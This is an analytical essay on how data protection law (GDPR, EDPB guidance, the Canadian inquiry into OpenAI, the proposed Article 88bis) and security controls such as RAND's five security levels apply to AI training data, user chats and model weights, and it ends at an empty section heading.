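# Data Protection and Security Controls over AI Training Data: How They Differ, Overlap and Conflict

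## Training data, user data and model weights: the terms

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, hold text and images from the public web, licensed books and databases, their users' messages, and the models themselves, which are also files. Two regimes apply to this data. The first combines data protection law and data governance. Data protection law sets conditions on how and when organisations may collect, use, keep and share information about people. Its main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Data governance is an organisation's own rules on the origin, permitted use, quality, retention and deletion of its data, whether or not the data concerns people. The second regime is security controls, the technical and organisational measures that stop unauthorised people or programs from reading,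 copying or altering an asset.

Data protection rules and security controls often cover the same files, which makes them easy to confuse. But a company can secure a dataset it had no right to collect, or leave a lawful one on an open server. The two can also conflict, because detecting attackers requires records of what users did, and privacy rules put pressure on companies to delete such records.

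### One conversation

Suppose a woman with a personal account uploads a letter about her brother's biopsy to a chatbot and asks what the wording means. The letter gives her brother's name and date of birth, the hospital and the surgeon. It may pass through half a dozen places in the developer's systems, and each raises the separate questions of whether the company is allowed to handle the letter this way and whether someone could steal it.

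To reply, the company's servers must receive the letter and the question, along with details that her browser sends automatically, such as her IP address and device type. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, in its June 2026 version, lists all of this data. Software splits the text into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and the model uses them to predict how the text should continue, one token at a time. OpenAI's legal basis for this step is its contract with the user, since no service can answer a question without reading it. The brother has no contract. When a user's request involves other people, Google relies on legitimate interest, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it. This GDPR legal basis doesn't require consent, but the interest must be real, the processing must be necessary, and the interest must be balanced against the person's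 rights. To protect against theft, Anthropic encrypts consumer chats on their way to its servers and in storage. The model still needs readable text while it computes, so an intruder with access to the machine at that time could read the letter.

The chat then goes into her history. OpenAI and Anthropic keep it there until she deletes it, and normally clear it from their systems within 30 days after that. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot access chats, except those that a user submits as feedback or that the company needs to enforce its usage rules. Anthropic also limits employees to the systems their work requires (the principle of least privilege) and divides its network into segments so that a break-in at one point does not give access to the rest. Chats can also become public without a break-in. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford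 analysis of six US developers' privacy policies, notes that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared with others, and removed the feature after a public backlash.

Automated classifiers scan conversations for signs of fraud, attacks and other prohibited uses. They make mistakes, so they may flag a harmless question about a biopsy. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. OpenAI may also keep data after the user deletes it, if it needs the data to deal with fraud and abuse. Providers justify this retention by arguing that they cannot stop misuse without seeing it, but it gathers the most compromising conversations in one log, which makes the log a target for theft.

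People may also read the chat. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, some of whom work for outside firms, who judge whether the replies were inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google first disconnects the chat from the user's account, but this does not remove the brother's name from the letter, so Google is right to warn users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. King and colleagues cite a case at Meta in which contract workers who reviewed chats told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one person from the transcripts, although nobody had broken into Meta's systems. Once Google has disconnected a reviewed chat, deleting the account's activity no longer deletes that chat, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

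Whether the chat helps train a later model depends mostly on a setting. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic (2025) changed its consumer terms so that users had to select a training setting to keep using Claude, its chatbot. Anthropic describes the result as users allowing the use of their chats, while King and colleagues count it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. They conclude that all six developers appear to train on chats by default. Their evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention the subject, so they relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface.

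Selecting the letter for training creates another copy in another system, with another group of staff. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes how, at this stage, the company removes the link to the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. The same page lists safety flags as a separate ground for use, so Anthropic may use a flagged chat to train the models its safety staff work with, even if the user never switched on the training setting.

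The last stage is the model itself, which consists of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. In training, a program repeatedly has the model predict the next token of a text, compares the prediction with the actual token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. What remains of the biopsy letter is a tiny part of many small adjustments. Models can memorise passages, that is, store them in a form that somebody could recover, although Anthropic correctly stresses that the model file does not store text like a database. Anthropic removes repeated passages before training to make a model less likely to reproduce its training data. If the woman deletes the chat at this stage, Anthropic will leave it out of future training, but it stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. A thief who copied the weights would also get any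 trace of the chat that they contain.

### What a developer holds

User chats are only one part of the data a developer holds, and they enter training late. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns the patterns of language and basic facts from an enormous body of text and other material. Post-training then makes the model useful and safer, partly through people's ratings of its answers and partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use scraped and licensed material mainly in pre-training and human feedback mainly in post-training.

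| Holding | What is in it | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped corpora | Web pages, code, images and video that crawlers collect | Yes, incidentally and in bulk |
| Licensed or purchased data | Books, forum posts, datasets from businesses | Often |
| User conversations | Prompts, replies, uploaded files | Nearly always |
| Account and device records | Names, payment details, IP addresses | Always |
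| Feedback and contractor records | Ratings, sample answers by paid workers, the workers' own details | Usually |
| Safety logs | Flagged chats, classifier scores, records of bans | Usually |
| Internally generated data | Text and exercises that staff or models produce | Seldom |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | Disputed |
| Training code and methods | Software, settings, data recipes | Seldom |

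Developers who crawl the web for training data generally aren't seeking personal data, but they collect it because so much of the web is about people. Anthropic's crawler, for example, visits only publicly accessible pages, does not bypass passwords and follows robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. It still collects names, contact details and biographical facts. King and colleagues note that web corpora can also include personal information from published data breaches. Data leaked from one company can therefore end up in another's training data, and the second company is accountable for using it, however well it secures its own copy.

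AI companies tend to expand account records for safety reasons. The July 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* adds data from age and identity checks, which the company may request to keep its services secure. AI companies also hold records on staff and contractors, for whom OpenAI has a separate privacy notice.

Contractors also matter because they hold the developer's material on systems the developer does not run. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly the work of the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that sat in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. It listed the websites that gig workers should use or avoid when helping to improve Claude's answers. Such a list reveals something about how a developer trains its model but little about any living person, so the leak was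 a security failure with little bearing on privacy.

Model weights and training code are the clearest examples of assets that developers protect for reasons other than privacy. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the security of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker that the security should withstand. The concern is that a rival, a criminal group or a foreign state might obtain the model and run it without the developer's safeguards.

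### Personal data, controllers and processors

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information need not be secret or embarrassing, so a surgeon's name on a hospital's website is personal data. American law often defines the term differently. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest of the US state privacy laws, excludes most publicly available information, as King and colleagues point out, so a scraped web page can be covered by the GDPR but not by the California law.

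The definition covers people who are identifiable, so a text that a company calls de-identified may still be personal data. The hospital, the date and an unusual diagnosis might point to the brother even if somebody blacked out his name. Conversations are especially hard to de-identify. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV. A form would record only the diagnosis, but a chat in which that person seeks advice may also reveal how they were infected.

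Data protection law assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles it on the controller's instructions. An AI company's role depends largely on the type of account. With a consumer account, such as the free version of ChatGPT or Claude, the company is the controller and must have a lawful basis for each purpose. With a business account, or when a firm connects its own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), the customer is the controller. If the hospital's clerk pasted the biopsy letter into a business version of Claude, the hospital would be the controller and Anthropic its processor. Anthropic would have no right to train on the letter unless the hospital had joined a special programme. OpenAI also leaves business data out of training unless the customer opts in. Employees gain less from this than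 their employer does, because administrators of an OpenAI business account may be able to read what staff type.

King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which business customers get by default a protection that ordinary users must ask for, if they can get it at all. In August 2026, however, the Indian newspaper Business Standard warned firms not to read a promise not to train on their data as a promise not to store it. Many business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. But since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of storage for access to the company's most capable models, so that the company can look for attacks that show up only across many requests. Approved reviewers can read the stored material only through a controlled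 path, and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. A processor that keeps its customers' text to police misuse of its own product is doing more than following their instructions.

### Data that concerns nobody

Data governance includes rules that have nothing to do with privacy, because much of what a developer holds describes no living person. For a scanned physics textbook, the developer has to know whether the licence covers model training. It also needs a record of provenance, meaning where the copy came from and what has happened to it since, in case the publisher objects or the licence runs out. It has to check the scan's quality too, because a model trained on garbled equations will learn them. Contracts can also affect retention. For example, how long Anthropic keeps training data depends partly on limits agreed with the organisations that supplied it.

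Some authors use the term "data governance" more broadly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) combines data quality, privacy law, intellectual property and cybersecurity in a single framework. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) treats data as a way to control dangerous capabilities. Its proposals include filtering harmful material out of training sets, requiring developers to report on their datasets, and planting canary tokens, which are distinctive strings that let a dataset's producer detect unauthorised use. The paper also recommends better security for datasets and for the algorithms that generate data.

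This broad usage suits a company that wants one department to look after everything, but it obscures the difference between theft and misuse of data. Hausenloy and colleagues emphasise that data is easy to copy. Because a copy leaves the original in place, a developer can have a dataset stolen without noticing anything missing. A developer can also misuse a dataset for years without any security control failing.

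Data protection law and data governance limit what the developer itself may do with the data it holds, for what purpose and for how long. Security controls help prevent people and programs from reading, copying or changing the developer's data, weights and code without its permission.

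## What data protection law requires of training and user data

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles every controller must follow. The controller needs a lawful basis for using personal data and must be open with people about how it uses their data. It may collect data only for specified purposes, and no more than those purposes require. It must keep the data accurate and delete it once it is no longer needed for those purposes. It must be able to demonstrate that it follows these principles, which the GDPR calls accountability. Article 5 also requires security, which Articles 32 and 33 cover in more detail.

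The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, years before companies began training chatbots on text from across the public web, so regulators have had to work out how its principles apply to training. The national authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which gave their first joint answer in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish authority requested the opinion because the national authorities had no common position. In July 2026 the EDPB published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) and took comments until 30 October. The draft applies to private organisations that scrape the web for training data or reuse a dataset somebody else scraped. It does not apply to data a company holds about its own users, so the 2024 opinion remains the EDPB's main guidance on chats.

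### The principles in a training run

A developer cannot avoid these duties by buying its data. Under the EDPB draft, a firm that scrapes data on a developer's documented instructions is normally a processor, and the developer is the controller. If the developer buys an existing dataset, the buyer and seller are each controllers for their own part of the processing, and the seller is not in principle responsible for what the buyer does with the data. Two companies that choose the sources together are jointly responsible.

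Read strictly, the GDPR's transparency duty would require a developer to contact everyone whose data it scraped, but the regulation makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's examples, a developer that collects 20 years of social media pages and forum posts, without direct identifiers, need not contact each person. One that fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, must inform them individually. A developer covered by the exception must still publish a notice that describes its crawler and lists its sources as fully as it can.

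Purpose limitation matters most when a company already has the data. The woman in the earlier example uploaded her brother's biopsy letter to learn what it meant. Training a later model on the letter is a separate purpose, which needs its own lawful basis and must be compatible with the first. The French regulator CNIL, in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, distinguishes a purpose, the specific reason for processing the data, from an interest, the broader benefit the company hopes to gain. "Better AI" is an interest, so a company that gives it as its purpose has barely specified why it is processing the data.

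Minimisation allows training on huge volumes of text but forbids collecting personal data that the model does not need, and the EDPB expects developers to assess that need before crawling starts. This is hard with an untargeted crawler, which follows every link it finds and can reach a large part of the internet from a few starting addresses. The EDPB wants developers to set collection criteria, consider synthetic data, leave out sites that minors mainly use, and respect sites that refuse crawlers through robots.txt or CAPTCHA tests. During collection, software can remove data with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. Each page affects the model so little that a developer can hardly ever show that a particular page about a private person was necessary, so in practice minimisation has to apply to types of site and identifier.

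The EDPB recommends using official or well-maintained sources, timestamping each item and spot-checking random samples to keep data accurate. It also wants developers to consider what the finished model will output about people. OpenAI had not done enough of this with its early chatbots, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which summarises a three-year inquiry by four Canadian regulators. The company had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had not assessed how accurate they were about individuals.

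The same inquiry found a weakness in OpenAI's storage limitation. The company had no retention schedule for the raw text it scraped, which it kept "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models". That period would not end as long as OpenAI kept planning new models.

Accountability is the hardest principle to apply to scraped data. The EDPB concedes that a developer may struggle to determine exactly whose data a large scraped dataset contains, and that the way to comply is then "not obvious", but it still holds the developer to the duty. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft, welcomes the EDPB's admissions on this point and on the difficulty of making models unlearn what they have learned, but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements to fit these limits. That criticism seems right. A developer that does not know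 what it holds cannot prove that it holds only what it needs, so the most it can document is the care it took in collecting the data.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the EDPB leaves regulators to decide case by case whether the developer's later use of the model is also unlawful. Unlawful training can also affect other companies that use the model, so before using it they should check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement.

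### Scraped text and the legitimate-interest test

Consent, the best-known lawful basis, rarely fits scraping because developers have no relationship with the people whose pages they copy and usually cannot identify them. The EDPB adds that posting something publicly does not amount to consent to scraping, and neither does the absence of a robots.txt file on a website. Developers therefore rely on legitimate interest and must meet all three of its conditions.

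The first condition, which few developers will fail, is that the interest is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts developing a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest. For a general-purpose model, whose eventual uses are unknown, it recommends describing why the model is being developed, including whether the aim is commercial or scientific.

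The scraping must also be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no equally effective but less intrusive method is available. The word "equally" helps developers, because a smaller or synthetic corpus may produce a worse model. But it does not justify collecting everything. Scraping people-search sites, for example, is not necessary if the developer could exclude them without measurable loss.

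Most disputes will be about the final condition, the balancing test, in which the developer must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. The EDPB lists many considerations in those people's favour. A model, especially one connected to web search, could help identify someone who posted anonymously. People who know that companies collect whatever they post may censor themselves. Scraped pages can include location data, financial details and facts about children. Once a model is trained, the developer cannot easily remove a person's data from it.

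The balance also depends on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB considers that people can expect AI developers to use their posts if they post on an open platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen. It considers that they can't expect this if the platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training. This rule is workable for developers, who can check a robots.txt file more easily than they can find out what each person expected. However, it makes a person's rights depend on a website operator's choices, and the operator may have blocked crawlers to protect advertising revenue or allowed them out of indifference.

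If the balancing test for legitimate interest goes against a developer, the developer can add safeguards to change the result. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count. Among those that do, the EDPB lists skipping pages behind a login, publishing an updated list of scraped sites, and keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection begins. In one of its examples, an organisation collects many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, and takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or prevent their malicious reuse. It cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, an organisation will generally pass the test if it uses only freely accessible text that people have clearly made public themselves, excludes works whose owners have objected to data mining, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people use their rights.

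Frontier developers fall somewhere between the two. They use safeguards, but a corpus with forum posts, news articles and reviews contains much that people wrote about others, who never made anything public themselves. The draft therefore lists ways for frontier developers to strengthen their case but does not assure them that they have a valid one.

### The same test on a service's own chats

Unlike with a scraped page, the company knows who typed a chat, so it can show that person a notice and ask for consent. If it relies on legitimate interest instead, it has to pass the same three steps, and the interest is again easy to establish.

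Necessity is more open to argument. Developers could train instead on chats from users who agreed, conversations by paid workers, or synthetic conversations, but they can argue that none of these fully shows how ordinary people phrase their questions and where the answers fail them. This argument is partly persuasive. The Canadian regulators accepted that using chats was effective in improving ChatGPT's answers, and that the benefits were proportionate to the privacy risk that remained after OpenAI filtered the chats. But the argument is stronger for training on some chats than on all of them, and the EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data involved.

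In the balancing test, the EDPB considers the relationship between the person and the company, the nature of the service, the privacy settings and the possible further uses of the model. All of these make training easier to foresee for an account holder than for somebody whose old blog a crawler found. But publishing a privacy policy is not enough to create an expectation, because the EDPB's scraping draft states that meeting the duty to inform does not by itself show that people could expect the processing. A clear notice at sign-up and a setting that takes effect before any training would be stronger evidence.

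None of this helps the woman's brother, who has no account, has seen no notice and cannot use the switch. He would hardly expect a company he has never dealt with to train a model on his diagnosis. Training on a chat can therefore pass the balancing test for the person who typed it but fail for the person it describes. The developer doesn't know who he is, so it cannot ask his permission. Its main option is to remove his details before training.

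### Sensitive data and the right to object

The biopsy letter raises a further problem because it concerns health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, including data on health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but legitimate interest is not, so a developer needs an Article 9 exception in addition to an ordinary lawful basis.

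Strictly applied, this prohibition would rule out most web-scale training, since no crawler can avoid every mention of somebody's illness or politics. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines, the EU Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In effect, the operator has to act when a person complains about a search result, but does not have to vet the whole web beforehand. The EDPB considers that the judgment can be relevant to AI training if the sensitive data is incidental and residual, meaning that the developer did not want it and took measures to keep it out.

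A developer that relies on the judgment must filter out sensitive data, and sites that typically contain it, before collection. It must also delete any sensitive data it finds later, including in response to a plausible request from a person. During development, it must test whether attackers can extract such data and must filter the model's outputs. After release, it must monitor the system's outputs and correct failures immediately.

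The analogy with search engines is strained. A search engine links to a page that stays where it is, and can remove the link when somebody objects. Training copies the text and adjusts the model's weights, so the developer can't answer an objection by removing a link. The EDPB leaves room for this criticism by requiring each controller to show that its activity has relevant similarities with a search engine's. It has not said that training a model qualifies, so developers who rely on the judgment are taking a legal risk. The judgment would help even less with chats. A company that invites people to ask about anything, and knows that they ask about their health, can't easily describe health data as incidental.

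When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 also lets a person object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This right is hard to use with scraped data because few people know that a crawler has copied their page. A developer that cannot tell whose data it holds does not have to collect more information merely to find out, so the person has to supply it. In the Canadian inquiry, OpenAI acted on correction and deletion requests only if it could verify that the information related uniquely to the person asking, and people with common names often could not pass that check. Those who passed were put on a blocklist that keeps their details out of ChatGPT's answers and future training runs but does not delete them from the existing model.

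### The Canadian findings on ChatGPT

In the Canadian inquiry, regulators applied legal principles to the training of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The inquiry began with a complaint to the federal privacy commissioner in April 2023, and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. The regulators interviewed OpenAI employees, tested ChatGPT in a federal laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, and published their findings on 6 May 2026. Canada's private-sector privacy laws rely mainly on consent, so the findings do not carry over directly to the GDPR, though the underlying principles are similar.

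The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but they called OpenAI's collection of training data overbroad and found its safeguards at the time insufficient. More than 99% of the pre-training data came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, which can contain details of people's health and political views, as well as information about children.

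OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices rejected this because some of the data was sensitive and few people in those years would have expected a company to train a model on their old posts. The three offices considered training on chats appropriate in itself but found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because its filters did not reliably remove sensitive details and many users did not know that human trainers might read their conversations. Quebec's regulator added that the setting for training on chats should have been off by default.

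The remaining findings concerned openness, accuracy, people's access to their data, retention and accountability. The most pointed of these, on accountability, was that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT before finalising a deletion policy or establishing how accurate the chatbot's statements about people were.

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the full report, records that OpenAI disputed the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It had nevertheless retired both models and introduced a new filter for personal data, and it made further commitments:

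- to publish a plain account of its privacy practices for Canadians when the report came out;
- to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before their first prompt, that the company may review their chats and train on them (by 6 August 2026);
- to make data exports easier to read, show that it has strong controls on old datasets it keeps as a scientific record, and test a block on requests for the names and birth dates of public figures' children (by 6 November 2026);
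- to report on its progress every quarter until it has met all the commitments.

These commitments omit two measures the regulators had recommended. The regulators had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with significant personal information, including social media and forums, and to untrain its models on data it had collected without consent or show why it could not.

The four offices drew different conclusions from the same facts:

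| Regulator | Conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Complaint justified, conditionally resolved | New safeguards and commitments sufficiently reduce the risk |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Complaint justified, unresolved | OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent their statutes require for scraped data |
| Quebec | Resolved conditionally on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention | OpenAI had not documented that people were informed or had consented |

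The split arises because British Columbia and Alberta define consent and its exceptions more tightly than federal law does. On their reading, no safeguard, including filtering, can make a model trained on scraped data lawful. Yet both provinces joined in monitoring OpenAI's commitments and did not order it to withdraw ChatGPT, although they, unlike the federal commissioner, can issue orders. For now, a company can breach provincial law and keep operating while regulators monitor its progress.

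The federal commissioner closed the case partly on the ground that the public now knows more about AI, so people's reasonable expectations have changed. But they have changed largely because companies trained models on public data without asking. If regulators generally follow this reasoning, a practice that people did not expect at first becomes easier to defend the longer it continues.

### Filtering as minimisation

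The federal commissioner also relied heavily on OpenAI's new filter. It detects and masks personal details in scraped and licensed text before pre-training, so the model doesn't learn from them. OpenAI uses it on chats too, in place of an outside company's product. The filter covers phone numbers, email addresses, home addresses, and the names and social media handles of private individuals. Masking these details is a direct form of data minimisation, because the developer keeps only the rest of the text.

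A filter of this kind can miss a name, which then stays in the training data, or mask something harmless, such as the name of a historical figure, which deprives the model of useful information. Developers have to trade one error against the other. OpenAI's filter must also decide who is a private individual, which is often unclear from the text and can change, for example when somebody stands for election.

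A filter that catches 98% of personal details would still leave twenty million in a corpus that contains a billion. The regulators' overview says the tool significantly limits the personal information in OpenAI's training data, but it gives no error rate. Readers therefore cannot judge how much is left, and the public has not seen the evidence behind the commissioner's confidence.

Masking also misses details that identify a person without naming them, such as the hospital and diagnosis in the biopsy letter. The kind of pattern matching the EDPB recommends is even weaker, because it recognises only details with a fixed format. Filtering therefore lowers the risk and strengthens a developer's case in the balancing test, but the GDPR still applies to a filtered web corpus.

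OpenAI's other measures vary in value. Removing duplicates helps to limit memorisation. OpenAI also lists tokenisation, the conversion of text into numbers, as a privacy measure, arguing that the model never processes personal information in its original form. That argument is weak because the same software converts the model's output back into text, including any names.

### Data quality under the AI Act

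Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets quality requirements for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Unlike data protection law, which governs whether a developer may use information about people, Article 10 applies whether or not the data is personal. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also document where the data came from, including the original purpose of collection if the data is personal, and examine it for biases that could harm people.

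A dataset can satisfy one of the two laws and breach the other. A collection of 100,000 job applications might represent the workforce well and contain few errors, but still be unlawful because the applicants never learned that a software company would train on them. A firm could also hold every application lawfully but have almost none from women over fifty, so the data would not represent the workforce. Article 10 does not apply to general-purpose models as such, so it affects frontier developers mostly through products built for high-risk uses.

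The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider European Commission package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of the AI part to 29 June 2026. The part that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal and is far more contentious.

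### The proposed Article 88bis

The Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, on legitimate interest and AI. According to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), the Cypriot presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, kept the article in February 2026 but in May reduced it to a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article. In September the Irish presidency restored it as Article 88bis. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

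The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes the September draft, which states that processing in the context of developing and operating an AI system or model "may be carried out for a legitimate interest" in accordance with Article 6(1)(f), the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests.

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, considers this a disaster. noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that the approved text makes processing in the context of AI automatically lawful, even for people who have never used an AI company's products and for data they entered decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to the duty to take technical and organisational measures, but noyb replies that these duties already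 apply to all processing, so the additions protect nobody. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) adds another objection: the GDPR has always judged processing by its purpose, whereas the new article would favour a technology. Schrems fears that companies could use AI to deliver personalised advertising without the consent it now requires.

Calling AI training "automatically lawful" overstates what the drafts would do. European Law Blog notes that the presidency's proposed negotiating mandate of 2 October would leave the wording of Article 6(1)(f) and its three-part test unchanged. On that reading, a company would still have to show that it needed the data and that people's rights did not outweigh its interest. More persuasively, the blog objects that the legislature would settle in advance part of what each controller must now establish case by case, and that the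 most useful clarification would be in a recital that will not appear in the consolidated GDPR.

The article's effect depends on how courts read it. If it only confirms that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, it changes little, because the EDPB already said so in 2024 and this first step of the test is the easiest to pass. If judges treat it as a sign that the legislature favours AI in the balancing test, the brother in the biopsy case loses much of his protection. Supporters could reply that developers need legal certainty before they invest, but the article provides little of it because the case-by-case test remains.

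Irish ministers have defended the change in general terms. When reporters asked the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, whether the presidency was putting AI innovation ahead of privacy, he said the balances "can be gotten right" (LBC, *Tánaiste calls for ‘balance’ in privacy and AI advancement*). The foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Neither minister addressed noyb's point about the safeguards in these remarks.

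Accounts of the Council text also differ on whether it changes the definition of personal data. According to The Paypers, noyb says the member states want to narrow the definition, which would often put identifiers such as IP addresses, social security numbers and tracking IDs outside the GDPR. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Council keeps the existing definition and adds Article 25a on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under this article, the same data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anybody. The firm traces the idea to a recent judgment of the EU Court of Justice.

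Both accounts can be true, because a rule about how to apply a definition can narrow what the definition covers without changing its wording. The effect on training would depend on the type of data. A hospital could pseudonymise a table of test results and pass it to a developer, for whom the data might then fall outside the GDPR. Chats and web pages are less likely to fall outside it, because the text itself often identifies the person.

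The Council also supports an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, with added safeguards. If the exception became law, developers would have less need to rely on a judgment about search engines. As of late October, the European Parliament had not adopted its position, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. Until the two agree, the current Articles 6 and 9 apply to every training run that uses Europeans' data.

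## What security controls on model assets protect against

In threat modelling, a security team starts with an asset, such as a file of model weights, and asks who might want to steal or alter it. The team then estimates how much skill, time and money that attacker has, and chooses controls that would stop the attempt. The attacker matters because defences that stop one do little against another. A password policy and prompt software updates will defeat a hobbyist, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe an engineer or tamper with equipment before the company buys it. No company can afford to defend everything against everyone, so companies use threat modelling largely to decide where to spend.

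### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) applied this method to frontier models, and its five levels have since become a common reference for developers. It focuses on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. It cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

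Weights are also easier to guard than the developer's other secrets. They take up terabytes, so an unusual transfer stands out, and few people need to read the whole file. The architecture, meaning the model's structure before training, is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND left training data out partly because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so they lack exclusive control of it.

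This makes sense for data that a thief could crawl instead of stealing, but not for user conversations, which only the developer holds. It also ignores the harm a leak could do to the people in the data. The omission is reasonable because RAND set out to write about weights, but a company that reaches SL4 for its weights may protect its chat logs much less well.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND found real cases of most of them, and some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts helped score each technique's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five classes of attacker. RAND generally placed a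 countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight of the techniques scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state-backed attackers, so a company worried only about criminals can largely ignore those eight.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
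| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption in storage and transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Few central copies, restricted software interfaces, approval by several people, insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
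| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | Storage on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, trusted suppliers only |

Each level includes the controls of those below it. The higher levels also require independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL3 groups disgruntled researchers with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. At SL4, companies can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

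The scale is a structured summary of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A claim to meet SL2 is therefore better supported than a claim to meet SL4. RAND measured attackers by their staff, time and budget, and warned that the feasibility of some techniques could change substantially. The scale is becoming outdated because, as AI does more of the work of hacking, $10,000 buys a stronger attack than it did in 2024. The controls listed for SL2 may no longer stop the attacker they were meant for.

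A high security level also depends on there being no weak spots, since extra spending on software security does not make up for an unguarded door or a forgotten copy of the weights. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, mentioned that some labs still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail RAND's test for SL2.

### The SL5 standard and how its controls work

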